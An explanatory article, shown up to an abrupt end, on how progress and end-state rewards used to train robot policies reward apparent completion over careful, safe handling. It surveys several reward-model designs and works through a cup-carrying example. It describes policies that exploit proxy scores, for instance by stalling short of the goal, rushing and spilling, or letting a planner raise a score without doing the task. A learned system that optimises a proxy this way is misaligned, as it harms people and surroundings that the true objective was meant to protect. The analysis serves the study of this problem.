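# Progress and end-state rewards in robot learning, and how they favour apparent progress over careful and safe execution

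## What these rewards measure and why robots are trained on them

Progress rewards and end-state rewards are scores that engineers use to train robots on physical tasks, such as stacking bowls, folding cloth or pulling out a drawer. A progress reward measures how far the task appears to have advanced, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An end-state reward measures how closely the scene resembles the finished task. Both are surrogate rewards, measurable signals that stand in for what people want from the robot. Engineers used to write these scores by hand for each task. Many now use a reward model, which is trained to score robot behaviour from camera images and a description of the task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour. With either type of reward, a robot can earn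 a full score for reaching or nearly reaching the finished state, even if it handles things badly on the way.

### Policy, rollout, reward and return

A learning robot runs a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that chooses the robot's next action from what its cameras and joint sensors record. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from start to end. Most policies for handling objects are first trained by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task, and the network learns to reproduce the actions in these successful rollouts, which are called demonstrations. Imitation can make a policy only about as good as its demonstrations. To improve it further, engineers use reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task repeatedly and training makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely.

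The score for a single step is the reward. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole rollout, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full. With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later is multiplied by about 0.37. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting is useful in tasks with no natural end, where an undiscounted sum of rewards could grow without limit. As a side effect, discounting makes the same success worth more the sooner it comes, which matters for robots.

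Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average return. The policy starts with some behaviours learned from demonstrations, but the search optimises only the return. If two rollouts earn the same reward but one scratches the table, training does not favour the one that left it undamaged.

### Why a reward for success alone teaches slowly

The obvious reward is 1 if the robot finishes the task and 0 if it does not. This reward is easy to specify, but *ARM* (2026) notes that on long tasks, training on it often fails to settle on a good policy.

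If a task has ten stages and a robot gets each stage right half the time, it finishes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If only completion is rewarded, the other 999 attempts all earn 0, whether the robot failed at the first stage or the tenth, so it has almost nothing to learn from until it happens to succeed. A thousand attempts is a lot on a physical robot, because each one takes time and someone has to put the objects back.

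Training on failed rollouts can also penalise correct actions. Common training methods estimate how much better or worse the result of each action was than expected, and a poor result late in the task lowers the estimates for earlier actions. If a robot completes four stages correctly and drops the object in the fifth, the four correct stages are marked down too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this credit contamination in *AtomicRL* and point out that it gets worse as tasks get longer.

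A score for partial progress fills the gap. With a progress reward, a robot might earn 0.5 for pulling a drawer halfway out. If the reward works as intended, the score falls when the robot pushes the drawer shut again. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage over a success signal at the end, which does not show whether a given action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work. An end-state reward is coarser because it usually comes once, after the rollout, but it still scores a near miss higher than an attempt in which nothing moved.

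Such a score has three common uses. The first is training a policy. The second is choosing among candidate actions while the robot is working. A fixed policy proposes several action sequences, the system predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the one with the highest predicted score. The third is filtering data, where engineers score recorded rollouts, keep the best, and train a policy to imitate them.

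Liang and colleagues argue that a score used for choosing and filtering only has to put the candidates in the right order. Even that can go wrong, and they cite a test in which a badly matched scorer cut a policy's success in simulation to under a fifth on deliberately tricky instructions. A score used for training has to meet a higher standard, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score, including directions in which the score is wrong.

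### The evidence that progress scores help

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, ran a direct comparison of reward types. They used three tasks from Robomimic, a suite of simulated object-handling problems: Lift (pick up a cube), Can (move a can to a bin) and Square (fit a square nut over a peg). For each task they started from a policy already trained on demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning. The rewards came from a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text, which they had trained to score a video of the complete rollout. They trained it to give three kinds of score:

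- binary success, 1 or 0;
- continuous progress, any value from 0 to 1;
- five-level progress, a whole number from 1 to 5.

The simulator, which tracks the true state of the task, provided the labels for all of them. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies directly on the simulator's success signal, with no learned model in between. They averaged the results over three repeats with different random starting conditions (seeds).

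Both learned progress rewards did nearly as well as the true reward, while the learned binary reward did clearly worse. The continuous and five-level progress scores differed little in performance, and Lee and colleagues chose five levels for their later work because people find them easier to apply consistently.

This is good evidence that a learned model of progress trains policies better than a learned model of success. The case for progress scores is still limited, because the benchmark was itself a binary success reward and no other reward beat it. The experiment also did not test step-by-step feedback, since every reward arrived once per rollout. A plausible reason for the progress model's advantage is that its mistakes distort the reward less. When a binary scorer errs, it turns a failure into a full success or the reverse, while a five-level scorer that is off by one level still gives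 a roughly correct signal. In the same simulated tasks, the five-level scorer's accuracy on rollouts it had not seen in training correlated strongly with the resulting policy's performance (0.83).

On a real arm the pattern was similar. Lee and colleagues trained policies on two tasks and then gave each policy 20 trials per task:

| Reward during training | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
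|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model from Google DeepMind | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B, their own five-level reward model | 50% | 80% |
| A person marking success or failure | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, the gap between 80% and 90% is two trials, so the drawer result is close to a tie. The human reward was again only success or failure. A progress score may therefore add little on tasks this short (at most 70 steps) if someone is willing to watch every rollout and mark it correctly. Progress scores are attractive because they don't require a person to watch the robot.

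On longer tasks, a score during the rollout seems to help modestly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took a deliberately weak starting policy on ten long simulated tasks and trained it with a standard algorithm. It reached 78.2% success with a success-only reward, 80.2% with a reward for each completed subtask and 81.8% with a continuous progress reward. They found that the progress reward helped most early on, when the policy rarely succeeded. Later it helped less and could pull training towards small local gains. When they changed the algorithm to limit credit contamination, all three figures rose to between 87.8% and 89.4%, and the subtask reward did slightly better than the progress reward. Much of the trouble with success-only rewards therefore came from how the algorithm assigned credit. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports stronger results for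 policies trained from scratch. Across 14 simulated tasks, rewards learned from videos of experts sped up training, and on several difficult tasks they matched or beat rewards that engineers designed by hand.

### Completion, execution quality and safety

All of these experiments count successes, but people who watch a robot work judge it on completion, execution quality and safety. Completion is whether the robot finished the task, or how far it got. Execution quality is how well it did the task, whether or not it finished, for example by keeping a stable grasp, making gentle contact and spilling nothing. Safety is whether it harmed or endangered people, itself or its surroundings.

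A success label records whether a robot completed a task, but not how carefully it did so. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots putting a peg into a hole in a box. One keeps the peg lined up throughout, while the other shoves the box out of position as it searches for the hole. Both get the peg in, so they receive the same label.

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested five types of policy on eight simulated two-armed tasks, recording success and other measures such as path length, jerkiness, collisions and dropped objects. The policy with the highest success rate on a task also scored best on the other measures in only 34 of 104 comparisons. These comparisons can mislead, because an arm that hardly moves scores well on smoothness and collisions. But policies that succeed about equally often also differ on these measures.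 In a box-packing task, two policies succeeded 54% and 48% of the time, and the slightly less successful one moved with a quarter of the jerk and took a path less than half as long.

The distinctions between completion, execution quality and safety depend partly on wording. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) counts a pouring task as a full success only if the robot spills no beads while picking up the small bowl and then gets more than half of them into the larger one. This rule makes part of execution quality a condition of completion, but a robot that scatters 40% of the beads during the pour still passes. Execution quality also overlaps with safety, because a water spill that would otherwise be a nuisance is dangerous if the water is boiling and a child is nearby.

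The main criticism of progress and end-state rewards is that they track completion and can miss execution quality and safety. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared reward models with human judgements of real robot videos and wrote that such rewards favour behaviour that is "getting there". The five-level scale in *RoboReward*, for instance, is applied only to the final state, so a collision halfway through that leaves no visible trace does not lower the score. A progress score does cover the middle of the rollout, but it measures advancement, and a clumsy robot can advance as fast as a careful one. Progress models can also misjudge completion itself, since according to *RARM* (2026) existing ones can give high rewards to scenes that look right but are physically wrong.

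### A cup, a tray and three rollouts

In an invented example, a robot has to carry a full cup to a tray. A rollout ends when the cup reaches the tray or after 200 steps. The progress score is the share of the distance covered, so it rises linearly while the robot moves and stays constant when the robot stops.

| Rollout | What the robot does | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches the tray in 100 steps without spilling | Rises by 0.01 a step to 1 at step 100 |
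| B | Reaches the tray in 40 steps and spills at step 20 | Rises by 0.025 a step to 1 at step 40; passes 0.5 at the spill |
| C | Covers 90% of the way in 10 steps and stops there | Rises by 0.09 a step to 0.9 at step 10, then stays at 0.9 until step 200 |

People rank A first but may well disagree about B and C, since B delivers a cup with less water in it and C never delivers one. The final progress scores are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.9 for C. The spill doesn't lower B's score because the score measures the cup's distance from the tray, which is the same with or without the water. A score that also compared the water level with the brim would reflect the loss, but someone would have to anticipate spilling and add that check.

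## Choosing where the progress score comes from

In the cup example, progress was a measurable distance. A robot that learns from camera images rarely has such a measurement, so engineers train a network to estimate progress from video. This requires a training target, the number the network should output for each frame or rollout. Targets can come from sources such as elapsed time, a picture of the finished task or people's annotations. *RoboValue* (2026) points out that the resulting models differ in what their predictions mean and in the evidence they use.

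The source of the progress score matters because it supplies the targets that the network is trained to match. If a careful and a careless execution have the same targets, training doesn't teach the network to score them differently. An ordinary movement can also count as progress or as a setback, depending on the source. In their survey, Liang and colleagues discuss a robot that backs away from an object to grip it better. A score that measures resemblance to the goal can fall because the scene looks less finished. A score trained on elapsed time can rise whether or not the retreat helped. A score that follows a written procedure can rise if the procedure includes the new grip.

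### Elapsed time in a demonstration

The easiest progress target to compute is elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the target t/T, so frame 25 of 100 gets 0.25 and the last frame gets 1. This assumes that the person steering the robot makes progress at a steady rate.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a score on this target. Their network R takes the video up to the current frame and the task instruction, and outputs a number. Training minimises the loss

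L = Σₜ (R(o₁…ₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ R(o′₁…ₜ, z)²

Here z is the instruction, o₁…ₜ are the frames so far of a demonstration that matches it, and o′₁…ₜ are frames from an unrelated video. The left-hand sum grows as the scores differ more from the time labels. The right-hand sum pushes the score towards 0 for the unrelated video. A score of 0.5 for frame 40 of a matching 100-frame video adds (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 to the loss, while the same score for a frame of an unrelated video adds 0.5² = 0.25.

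The method needs only about five demonstrations from the robot's own workspace for each of 15 to 20 tasks. The team added about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, which pools robot data from many laboratories. Fixed, pretrained networks turn the images and the instruction into vectors, and only a small network on top is trained. Because the training target is time, that network could lower its loss by working out each frame's place in the sequence and ignoring the scene. Zhang and colleagues therefore mark only the first frame with its position, which is enough for the network to distinguish pulling from pushing. They also train on clips that run partly backwards, with falling targets, so that the score can go down as well as up.

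*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same time labels with a much larger network. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an openly available VLM with about 4 billion parameters, and inserts a special marker after each video frame. At each marker, a small added network predicts progress using only that frame and earlier ones. This added network outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. If a target lies 30% of the way from one level to the next, the training label puts 0.7 on the lower level and 0.3 on the upper. The cross-entropy loss is high when the network gives those levels little probability. In use, the score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities.

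Predicting a probability for each of the ten levels helps when one image could come from several stages of a task. A robot with an empty gripper above a table may be about to start or may have just finished, and the network can put probability on both ends of the scale. But the averaged score is in the middle, so using only the average loses this information.

Robometer has a separate output for success, with a target of 0 for every frame before the last and 1 for the last. These labels are correct only if the recording stops when the task ends. In some datasets the operator kept recording for several frames too long, so the team inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

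Time labels are popular because every recording already has timestamps. Zhang and colleagues add that a fixed target makes training more stable than a relative one. Failed rollouts, however, have no obvious time label, because progress may rise and fall and the last frame should not be scored 1, as if the task were complete. Robometer learns from them by comparing pairs of rollouts instead.

Time labels also don't reflect how the robot got from one frame to the next. Suppose a person steers an arm through a 100-frame demonstration of putting a bowl on a shelf. At frame 40 the gripper hits the edge of the shelf, but nothing breaks and the bowl is in place by frame 100. The label for frame 40 is 40/100 = 0.4, the same as in a demonstration at the same pace without the collision. A network that scored the collision at 0.1 would have a higher loss than one that scored it at 0.4, so training discourages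 the network from giving the collision a lower score.

If the collision delays the operator by ten frames, the video has 110 frames and the label at frame 40 falls from 0.40 to 0.36. The label at frame 20, well before the collision, also falls, from 0.20 to 0.18. The delay affects labels throughout the video, so no single label identifies the collision.

Selecting demonstrations carefully does not solve this. Zhang and colleagues assume that their demonstrations are successful and of high quality. If so, the training data contain few collisions, and the network scores a collision by generalising from frames that look similar. The score may be low, but the time labels do not train the network to score collisions low.

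### Similarity to a goal picture or a sentence

A description of the finished task can replace elapsed time as the source of the score. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, turns pictures and sentences into vectors, with a picture's vector close to that of a sentence that describes it. Engineers can use the similarity between the current camera image and a sentence such as "the bowl is on the shelf" as a reward. This requires no robot data or further training. But CLIP learned to match captions with pictures, and a robot may have very different amounts of work left in two scenes that match a caption equally well.

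Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, trained a representation in which distance does reflect remaining work. The user supplies a picture g of the finished task, and the score of the current image o is

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where φ is a network that turns an image into a vector, and the bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two vectors. The score is 0 when the images have the same vector and becomes more negative as they move apart.

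The training data are videos of people doing everyday activities, from the large Ego4D collection. The method treats each clip as a successful attempt to reach its last frame. Every frame before the last carries a penalty of 1, and with a discount factor γ the total penalty from a frame n steps before the end is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is 6.5 for a frame 10 steps away and 8.8 for a frame 20 steps away, so distant steps add less. Training makes the distance between the vectors that represent frames follow this total. It pulls the first and last frames of a clip together while requiring neighbouring frames to differ by about one step's penalty, which spreads the frames in between roughly in order. The videos need no labels and no record of anyone's actions.

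With this score and a standard planning method, simulated robots solved about 30% of the test tasks, or about 45% with a larger search budget. With other pretrained image representations, a larger budget made results worse, because the planner found ways to raise the score without doing the task. Similarity in a general-purpose image representation is therefore a poor guide to progress, and training on the order of events helps. Because of this training, VIP, like ReWiND, bases its progress score on elapsed time, in this case on the pace of people in videos.

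LIV, a later model, extends this to language, scoring an image by its distance to either a goal image or a task description (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024, *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*).

The main advantage of similarity scores is that a new task needs only a picture or a sentence. However, Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress rewards that a sentence can leave out the physical details of a task, while a goal image makes the score sensitive to changes in viewpoint, robot, object appearance and layout.

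A similarity score compares only the current image with the goal image. In the bowl demonstration, a gripper touching the shelf looks almost the same as one passing a centimetre away, so the score at frame 40 hardly changes. At the end, the bowl is on the shelf and the image matches the goal. If the gripper had knocked the shelf out of place, the last image would differ from the goal image and the score could drop, whereas a time label cannot. However, small damage is easy to miss because a similarity computed over the whole image tends to average it away, and a harmless change of lighting may lower the score more than a cracked bowl does.

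### The judgement of a prompted model

A general-purpose VLM has learned from far more images than any robot dataset contains, and an engineer can ask it how much of the task is complete. Ma, Hejna and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they gave it a video's frames in order, its estimates tended to rise in a straight line, regardless of the task description or how well the robot did. They suspect that the model had learned from so many ordered videos that it used the frame order as a cue.

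Generative Value Learning (GVL) removes the cue by giving the model 30 frames from a video in random order, along with the task description. The model gives each frame a completion percentage from 0 to 100, taking its earlier answers into account to keep the numbers consistent. The first frame stays in place as an anchor. Without it the task could be impossible, because a video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played backwards.

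GVL needs no training, but adding examples to the prompt can improve it. The examples are other shuffled videos, including videos of people, with the correct percentages. Those percentages again come from time, since Ma and colleagues define the progress of an expert demonstration as t/T. GVL can respond to some clumsiness. If a robot tries the same grasp three times, the frames look alike and their percentages should stop rising, but the single blow at frame 40 produces no such repetition.

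Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that many open models understand the video well enough but are bad at writing down numbers. Their method avoids numbers altogether. It gives the model the video up to frame t, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True":

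rₜ = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

If this probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 during a rollout, the score rises from −4.6 to −0.7. The researchers tested several words and chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed rollouts. The method recovers the order of frames much better than GVL with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, but worse with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is probably because Gemini's interface wraps every prompt in a chat format, which also worsened the method's results on open models.

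To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale the scores within each rollout so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This is convenient for plotting but dangerous as a reward, because the best frame gets a 1 even in a failed rollout where the probability of "True" never exceeds 0.01. The rescaling also requires the whole rollout, so it cannot run while the robot is moving. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled curve only for display and for measuring order within a rollout, and use the raw score to tell success from failure.

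In their survey, Zhang and colleagues say that scores from models without reward training are better understood as a rough prior than as a calibrated measure of progress. The question put to the model also limits what the score can measure. GVL and TOPReward both prompt the model about completion, and a robot that hits the shelf and then places the bowl has completed the task. A VLM may well be able to recognise the collision if asked about it, but the collision does not change the correct answer to the completion question.

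### Signed change between two moments

People often find it easier to say whether things got better or worse than to score a single image. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on this kind of comparison. The model receives the task description and images of the start, the goal, a "before" state and an "after" state, usually from several cameras. It returns a number from −1 to 1, called a hop.

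Human annotators pick keyframes that divide each expert demonstration into subtasks. The method then samples the same number of points from each subtask and numbers them from 0 to M, and point i gets the progress label Φ = i/M. If a demonstration has three subtasks that last 100, 100 and 400 frames, each covers a third of the scale, whereas with plain time labels the longest would cover two thirds.

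The hop from a state p to a state q measures the change relative to the distance available in that direction. With progress 0 at the start and 1 at the goal, it is

- H = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / (1 − Φ_p) when q comes at or after p in the demonstration;
- H = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / Φ_p when q comes before p.

A move from 0.6 to 0.8 covers 0.2 of the remaining 0.4, so the hop is +0.5. A move from 0.6 back to 0.3 loses 0.3 of the 0.6 already gained, so the hop is −0.5. The two hops have the same size although the changes in progress differ.

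This scaling keeps total progress between 0 and 1, however many hops the system adds together. A model that predicts plain differences can overshoot. If progress is at 0.9, a mistaken prediction of +0.2 raises it to 1.1. With scaling, a mistaken hop of +0.5 from 0.9 gives 0.95, because the hop covers only half of the remaining 0.1.

Errors still build up over a long chain of hops, so Tan and colleagues average three estimates of the current progress:

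- **Incremental:** the previous estimate, updated by the latest hop. It responds well to small changes but drifts.
- **Forward-anchored:** the hop from the start to the current state. At a true progress of 0.6, this is 0.6.
- **Backward-anchored:** 1 plus the hop from the goal to the current state. At a true progress of 0.6, the hop is −0.4 and the estimate is again 0.6. It is most sensitive near the end of the task.

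If drift has pushed the incremental estimate to 0.75 and both anchored estimates are correct, the average is 0.65. The forward and backward estimates can also be checked against each other. Tan and colleagues observed that they tend to disagree in situations unlike the training data, where the model may give falsely high scores. When they disagree, an optional rule gives the new estimate less weight, which keeps the result closer to the previous estimate.

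Signed change suits robots that undo their own work, and wrist cameras let the model detect details that a single outside view hides. The model requires more from the user, who must supply a picture of the goal and, to adapt the model to a new task, one demonstration. Its definition of a setback is also narrow. The negative hops in training come from pairs of moments in expert demonstrations taken in reverse order, so a setback means a return to something like an earlier stage, which excludes damage such as a shelf scratched while putting a bowl away. If the progress labels in the bowl demonstration follow the frame numbers, the hop from frame 39 to frame 41 is 0.02/0.61, or about +0.03, with or without the collision between them.

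### Stages marked by people

Time labels work worst on tasks whose length varies. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that fold T-shirts, where flattening the shirt may take a few movements or many. When they labelled frames by elapsed time, the same state, a fully flattened shirt, got values anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A network trained on such labels receives contradictory targets for nearly identical pictures. A single distance to the finished picture does not help much either, because it barely reflects progress through the intermediate stages.

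SARM ties the scale to stages instead. The researchers write a list of subtasks for the job, and annotators watch each demonstration and mark where each subtask starts and ends. The method then computes the average share of time that each subtask takes across all demonstrations. For a frame in subtask k, the target is

y = P + a·τ

where P is the combined average share of all earlier subtasks, a is the average share of subtask k, and τ runs from 0 to 1 between the start and end of that subtask in this demonstration.

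Suppose grabbing the shirt takes 20% of the time on average, flattening 50% and folding 30%. A flattened shirt always gets a progress score of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and a shirt halfway through folding gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. With time labels, the flattened shirt would get 0.5 in a demonstration where the three stages took 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and 0.81 in one where they took 5, 60 and 15.

One of the model's networks estimates the stage from recent camera images and the robot's joint positions, and another uses that stage to estimate how far the robot is through it. The model adds the two estimates to get the progress score. As in ReWiND, only the first frame is marked with its position in the sequence.

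This makes the targets much more consistent, but each task needs a protocol and people to apply it. The protocol also allows only one way of doing the task. The researchers discarded demonstrations that did not contain the complete sequence of subtasks, so the scale does not account for shortcuts that skip a stage. Within each stage, progress is still measured by elapsed time.

SARM's annotators marked the first and last frames of each serious mistake, such as the arm hitting the table hard or a movement running completely in reverse. The researchers then excluded every demonstration with such a mistake from training. This makes sense if the aim is clean progress labels, but it means that the network is never trained on a hard blow to the table paired with a low target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that execution quality is hard to measure. They say it depends on hidden factors such as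 stable contact, which nobody can measure directly, and that the available substitutes, such as how long the task took, are crude.

### Time left to completion

Duration is itself the target in another group of models, which estimate how long the robot still needs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, object to the 0-to-1 scale because it has no fixed unit. A score of 0.5 may mean that five seconds remain in one demonstration and a minute in another. Their target for a frame at time t is

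v = max(0, t_G − t)

where t_G is the moment of completion. The result is in seconds, and the score is −v, so it rises towards 0 as the robot approaches the goal.

The labels again come from timestamps, which allowed the team to use more than 7,000 hours of recordings of robots and people, cut into about 3 million clips. The only extra work is to find when the task is completed, because many recordings continue past that point. The network outputs probabilities over 256 time values between 0 and 636 seconds, spaced more closely near zero, where most of the targets lie. It also predicts the signed time difference between pairs of frames, whether the video matches the instruction, and whether the task succeeded, and it generates a description of the video.

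Time-based targets allow the same shortcuts here as in ReWiND and GVL. Huang and colleagues pick eight frames at irregular intervals, often present them out of order, and prevent the network from using its estimate for one frame when it estimates the next. Without these measures, the network could fit a smooth curve through the video and miss a setback. When the frames were not shuffled, the model's agreement with the correct ranking of rollouts fell from 0.70 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

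The company Physical Intelligence uses a related score to train its robot policy π*0.6. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, train a value function, which is a network that predicts the return from the current moment to the end of the rollout. The reward behind that return is

- 0 at the last step of a successful rollout;
- −C at the last step of a failed one, where C is a large constant;
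- −1 at every other step.

In a successful rollout, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left. The researchers divide it by the length of the task's longest rollout to keep it between −1 and 0, and the network predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of this value. The network builds on a VLM with 670 million parameters.

Unlike the time labels in a demonstration, this target can reflect bad execution when it has consequences. After a first round of training on demonstrations, the training data include the robot's own attempts, which people label as successes or failures. If a loose grip often leads to a dropped object, states with a loose grip get low targets. The label can also depend on quality. In the espresso task, a rollout counts as a success only if the robot finishes within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. If the training labels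 follow that rule, a spill makes the whole rollout a failure. The label does not record when the spill happened, so the network has to learn that from many examples.

Taking more time to be careful lowers the score. Suppose two robots hold the same cup in the same position. One takes 400 steps to set it down gently, and the other takes 200 steps and bangs it on the counter. If the longest rollout for the task is 1,000 steps, the targets at the shared starting point are −0.4 for the careful rollout and −0.2 for the fast one. A network that cannot tell the two apart in advance will predict a value between these targets, but the careful robot still receives a penalty of 1 for each of its extra 200 steps.

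The failure penalty, C, favours caution if haste causes failures. Suppose the careful robot never fails, while the fast one fails 5% of the time, and its failed attempts also last about 200 steps. Their average returns are −400 and −200 − 0.05C, so the careful robot has the higher return only if C is larger than 4,000. A large C can therefore reward caution, but only when caution prevents harms that people count as failures. If they don't count a dent in the counter as a failure, no value of C will penalise it.

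Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model's targets have this limit, since they assume the aim is roughly to finish in minimum time, and suggest adding costs for energy, safety or precision. When they used the model, RynnValue, to remove poor segments from training data, average success over four tasks rose from 35% to 42.5%, but success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to 0%. They think this was probably because external cameras could not show how firmly the robot held the box or how well the box lined up with the drawer, so the filter removed useful segments. A different target would not have fixed that, because the information was missing from the images.

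### A grade for the whole rollout

A grade given after the rollout avoids the question of what each frame is worth. RoboReward, the five-level model from Lee and colleagues, uses this rubric:

1. **No success:** nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. **Minimal progress:** there is a small but insufficient change towards the goal.
3. **Partial completion:** there is good progress, but the result breaks a major requirement or several requirements.
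4. **Near completion:** the result is right in place and intent but misses one minor requirement.
5. **Perfect completion:** the result meets every requirement.

Lee and colleagues gave every demonstration from Open X-Embodiment a score of 5 because they treated demonstrations as successes. RoboArena, a collection of real trials in which people evaluated robot policies, also provided natural failures. Its evaluators had scored progress from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted those scores to the five levels. Because most of the original data showed success, they also made synthetic negatives from the demonstrations. They used about 45,000 scored examples to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, leaving the part that processes images unchanged.

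Grades have advantages. A slow rollout can get a 5, so the target does not reward haste. People can grade failures directly, whereas failures have no natural time label. The word "requirement" also lets graders count some aspects of quality. If the instruction is to put the cup down upright, a rollout that leaves it on its side misses a requirement and gets a lower grade.

But the grade covers only the final state, so the bowl demonstration would get a 5 like every other demonstration in Open X-Embodiment, even though the video shows the blow at frame 40.

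### Matching the source to the task

For short tasks with rigid objects, time labels may be good enough, because demonstrations of these tasks differ little in pace. For cloth and other jobs of variable length, marked stages are worth the labour. A team with failed rollouts and people to label them can use grades or a value function. With any of these sources, the blow at frame 40 lowers the target only if it delays the task, changes what the cameras show afterwards, or leads someone to mark the rollout down.

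| Source of the score | Assumption | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (ReWiND, Robometer) | Demonstrations advance steadily | Anything that leaves the pace unchanged |
| Similarity to a goal (CLIP, VIP, LIV) | A scene that looks more finished is closer to the goal | What happened on the way; damage too small to alter the image much |
| Prompted VLM (GVL, TOPReward) | The model can judge completion | Faults that do not affect completion |
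| Signed change (Robo-Dopamine) | A setback looks like an earlier stage | Harm that leaves the task at the same stage |
| Marked stages (SARM) | One fixed sequence of subtasks | Shortcuts; quality within a stage |
| Time left (RynnValue, π*0.6) | Sooner is better | The worth of slow, careful handling; harm that nobody labels as failure |
| Final grade (RoboReward) | The final state shows how well the task went | Everything that leaves no trace at the end |

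## Turning the score into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which engineers can compute from a progress score in several ways. The choice of formula can matter as much as the accuracy of the score. In the cup example, the score measures the distance to the tray perfectly, yet one common formula gives the robot that never arrives far more reward than either of the other two.

Let Φ(s) stand for the score in state s, where a state is the arrangement of the robot and the objects at one moment. If a step takes the robot from state s to state s′, the usual rewards for that step are

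- the level, Φ(s′);
- the change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s);
- the potential-based shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which engineers add to a base reward such as 1 for success.

All of these are in use. CLIP similarity used directly as the reward is a level. An older imitation method, described in Zhang and colleagues' survey of progress rewards, rewards the change in estimated closeness to the goal. Robo-Dopamine uses the shaping term.

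### Rewarding the level

In the cup example, A is the careful rollout of 100 steps, B is the 40-step rollout with a spill, and C is the one that stalls at 90% from step 10 to step 200. If the reward at each step is the level and there is no discounting, A earns 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 1 = 50.5 and B earns 0.025 + 0.05 + … + 1 = 20.5. C earns about 5 on the way to 90% and then 0.9 at each of the remaining 190 steps, about 176 in total. Stopping short earns the most because reaching the tray ends both the rollout and the rewards. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the totals to 26.8, 15.9 and 74.0 but doesn't change their order.

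An engineer could add a bonus for finishing, but it would have to be about 170 to make the last stretch more rewarding than standing still. Another option is to keep the rollout going after the cup arrives, so that a cup on the tray earns 1 per step until step 200. The undiscounted totals are then 150.5 for A, 180.5 for B and still 176 for C. The hasty rollout, B, now scores higher than the stalled one, C, and the careful one, A, scores lowest.

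Level rewards remain attractive because they give a strong signal near the goal, where changes in the score can be tiny. *Reward-Zero* (2026) adds one for this reason, calculated by multiplying two factors. The first stays near zero far from the goal and rises smoothly as the score passes a threshold, and the second is 1 plus the latest change in the score. If a robot stops beyond the threshold, its score no longer changes, so the second factor is 1 and the robot still receives the first factor as reward at every step. Whether it would get more reward by finishing the task then depends on the size of the completion reward and the length of the rollout.

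### Rewarding the change

Rewarding the change removes the income from standing still. Without discounting, the rewards add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ₀

where Φₜ is the score after t steps and T is the last step. Every score between the start and the end appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. A and B both earn 1 and C earns 0.9.

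The total depends only on the first and last scores, so harm along the way brings no penalty if the final score is unaffected, even if the score drops for a while. Suppose a better reward model lowers B's score by 0.2 for five steps after the spill and then lets it recover. Without discounting, the drop and the recovery cancel, and B still earns 1. With γ = 0.99, B loses less than 0.01, because the recovery comes slightly later than the drop. Under a level reward, the same dip would reduce B's total by 1.0 without discounting. So when the reward is the change in score and the score recovers, a reward model can detect a spill correctly and the detection can still have almost no effect on training.

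Discounting also breaks the tie between A and B, but it puts B ahead, although people rank A first. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 0.63 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.86 for C, so A ranks last. C ranks first because it collects its 0.9 in the first ten steps, when discounting has little effect. With γ = 0.999, the returns are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.90, so C, the unfinished rollout, drops to last, but A still ranks below B.

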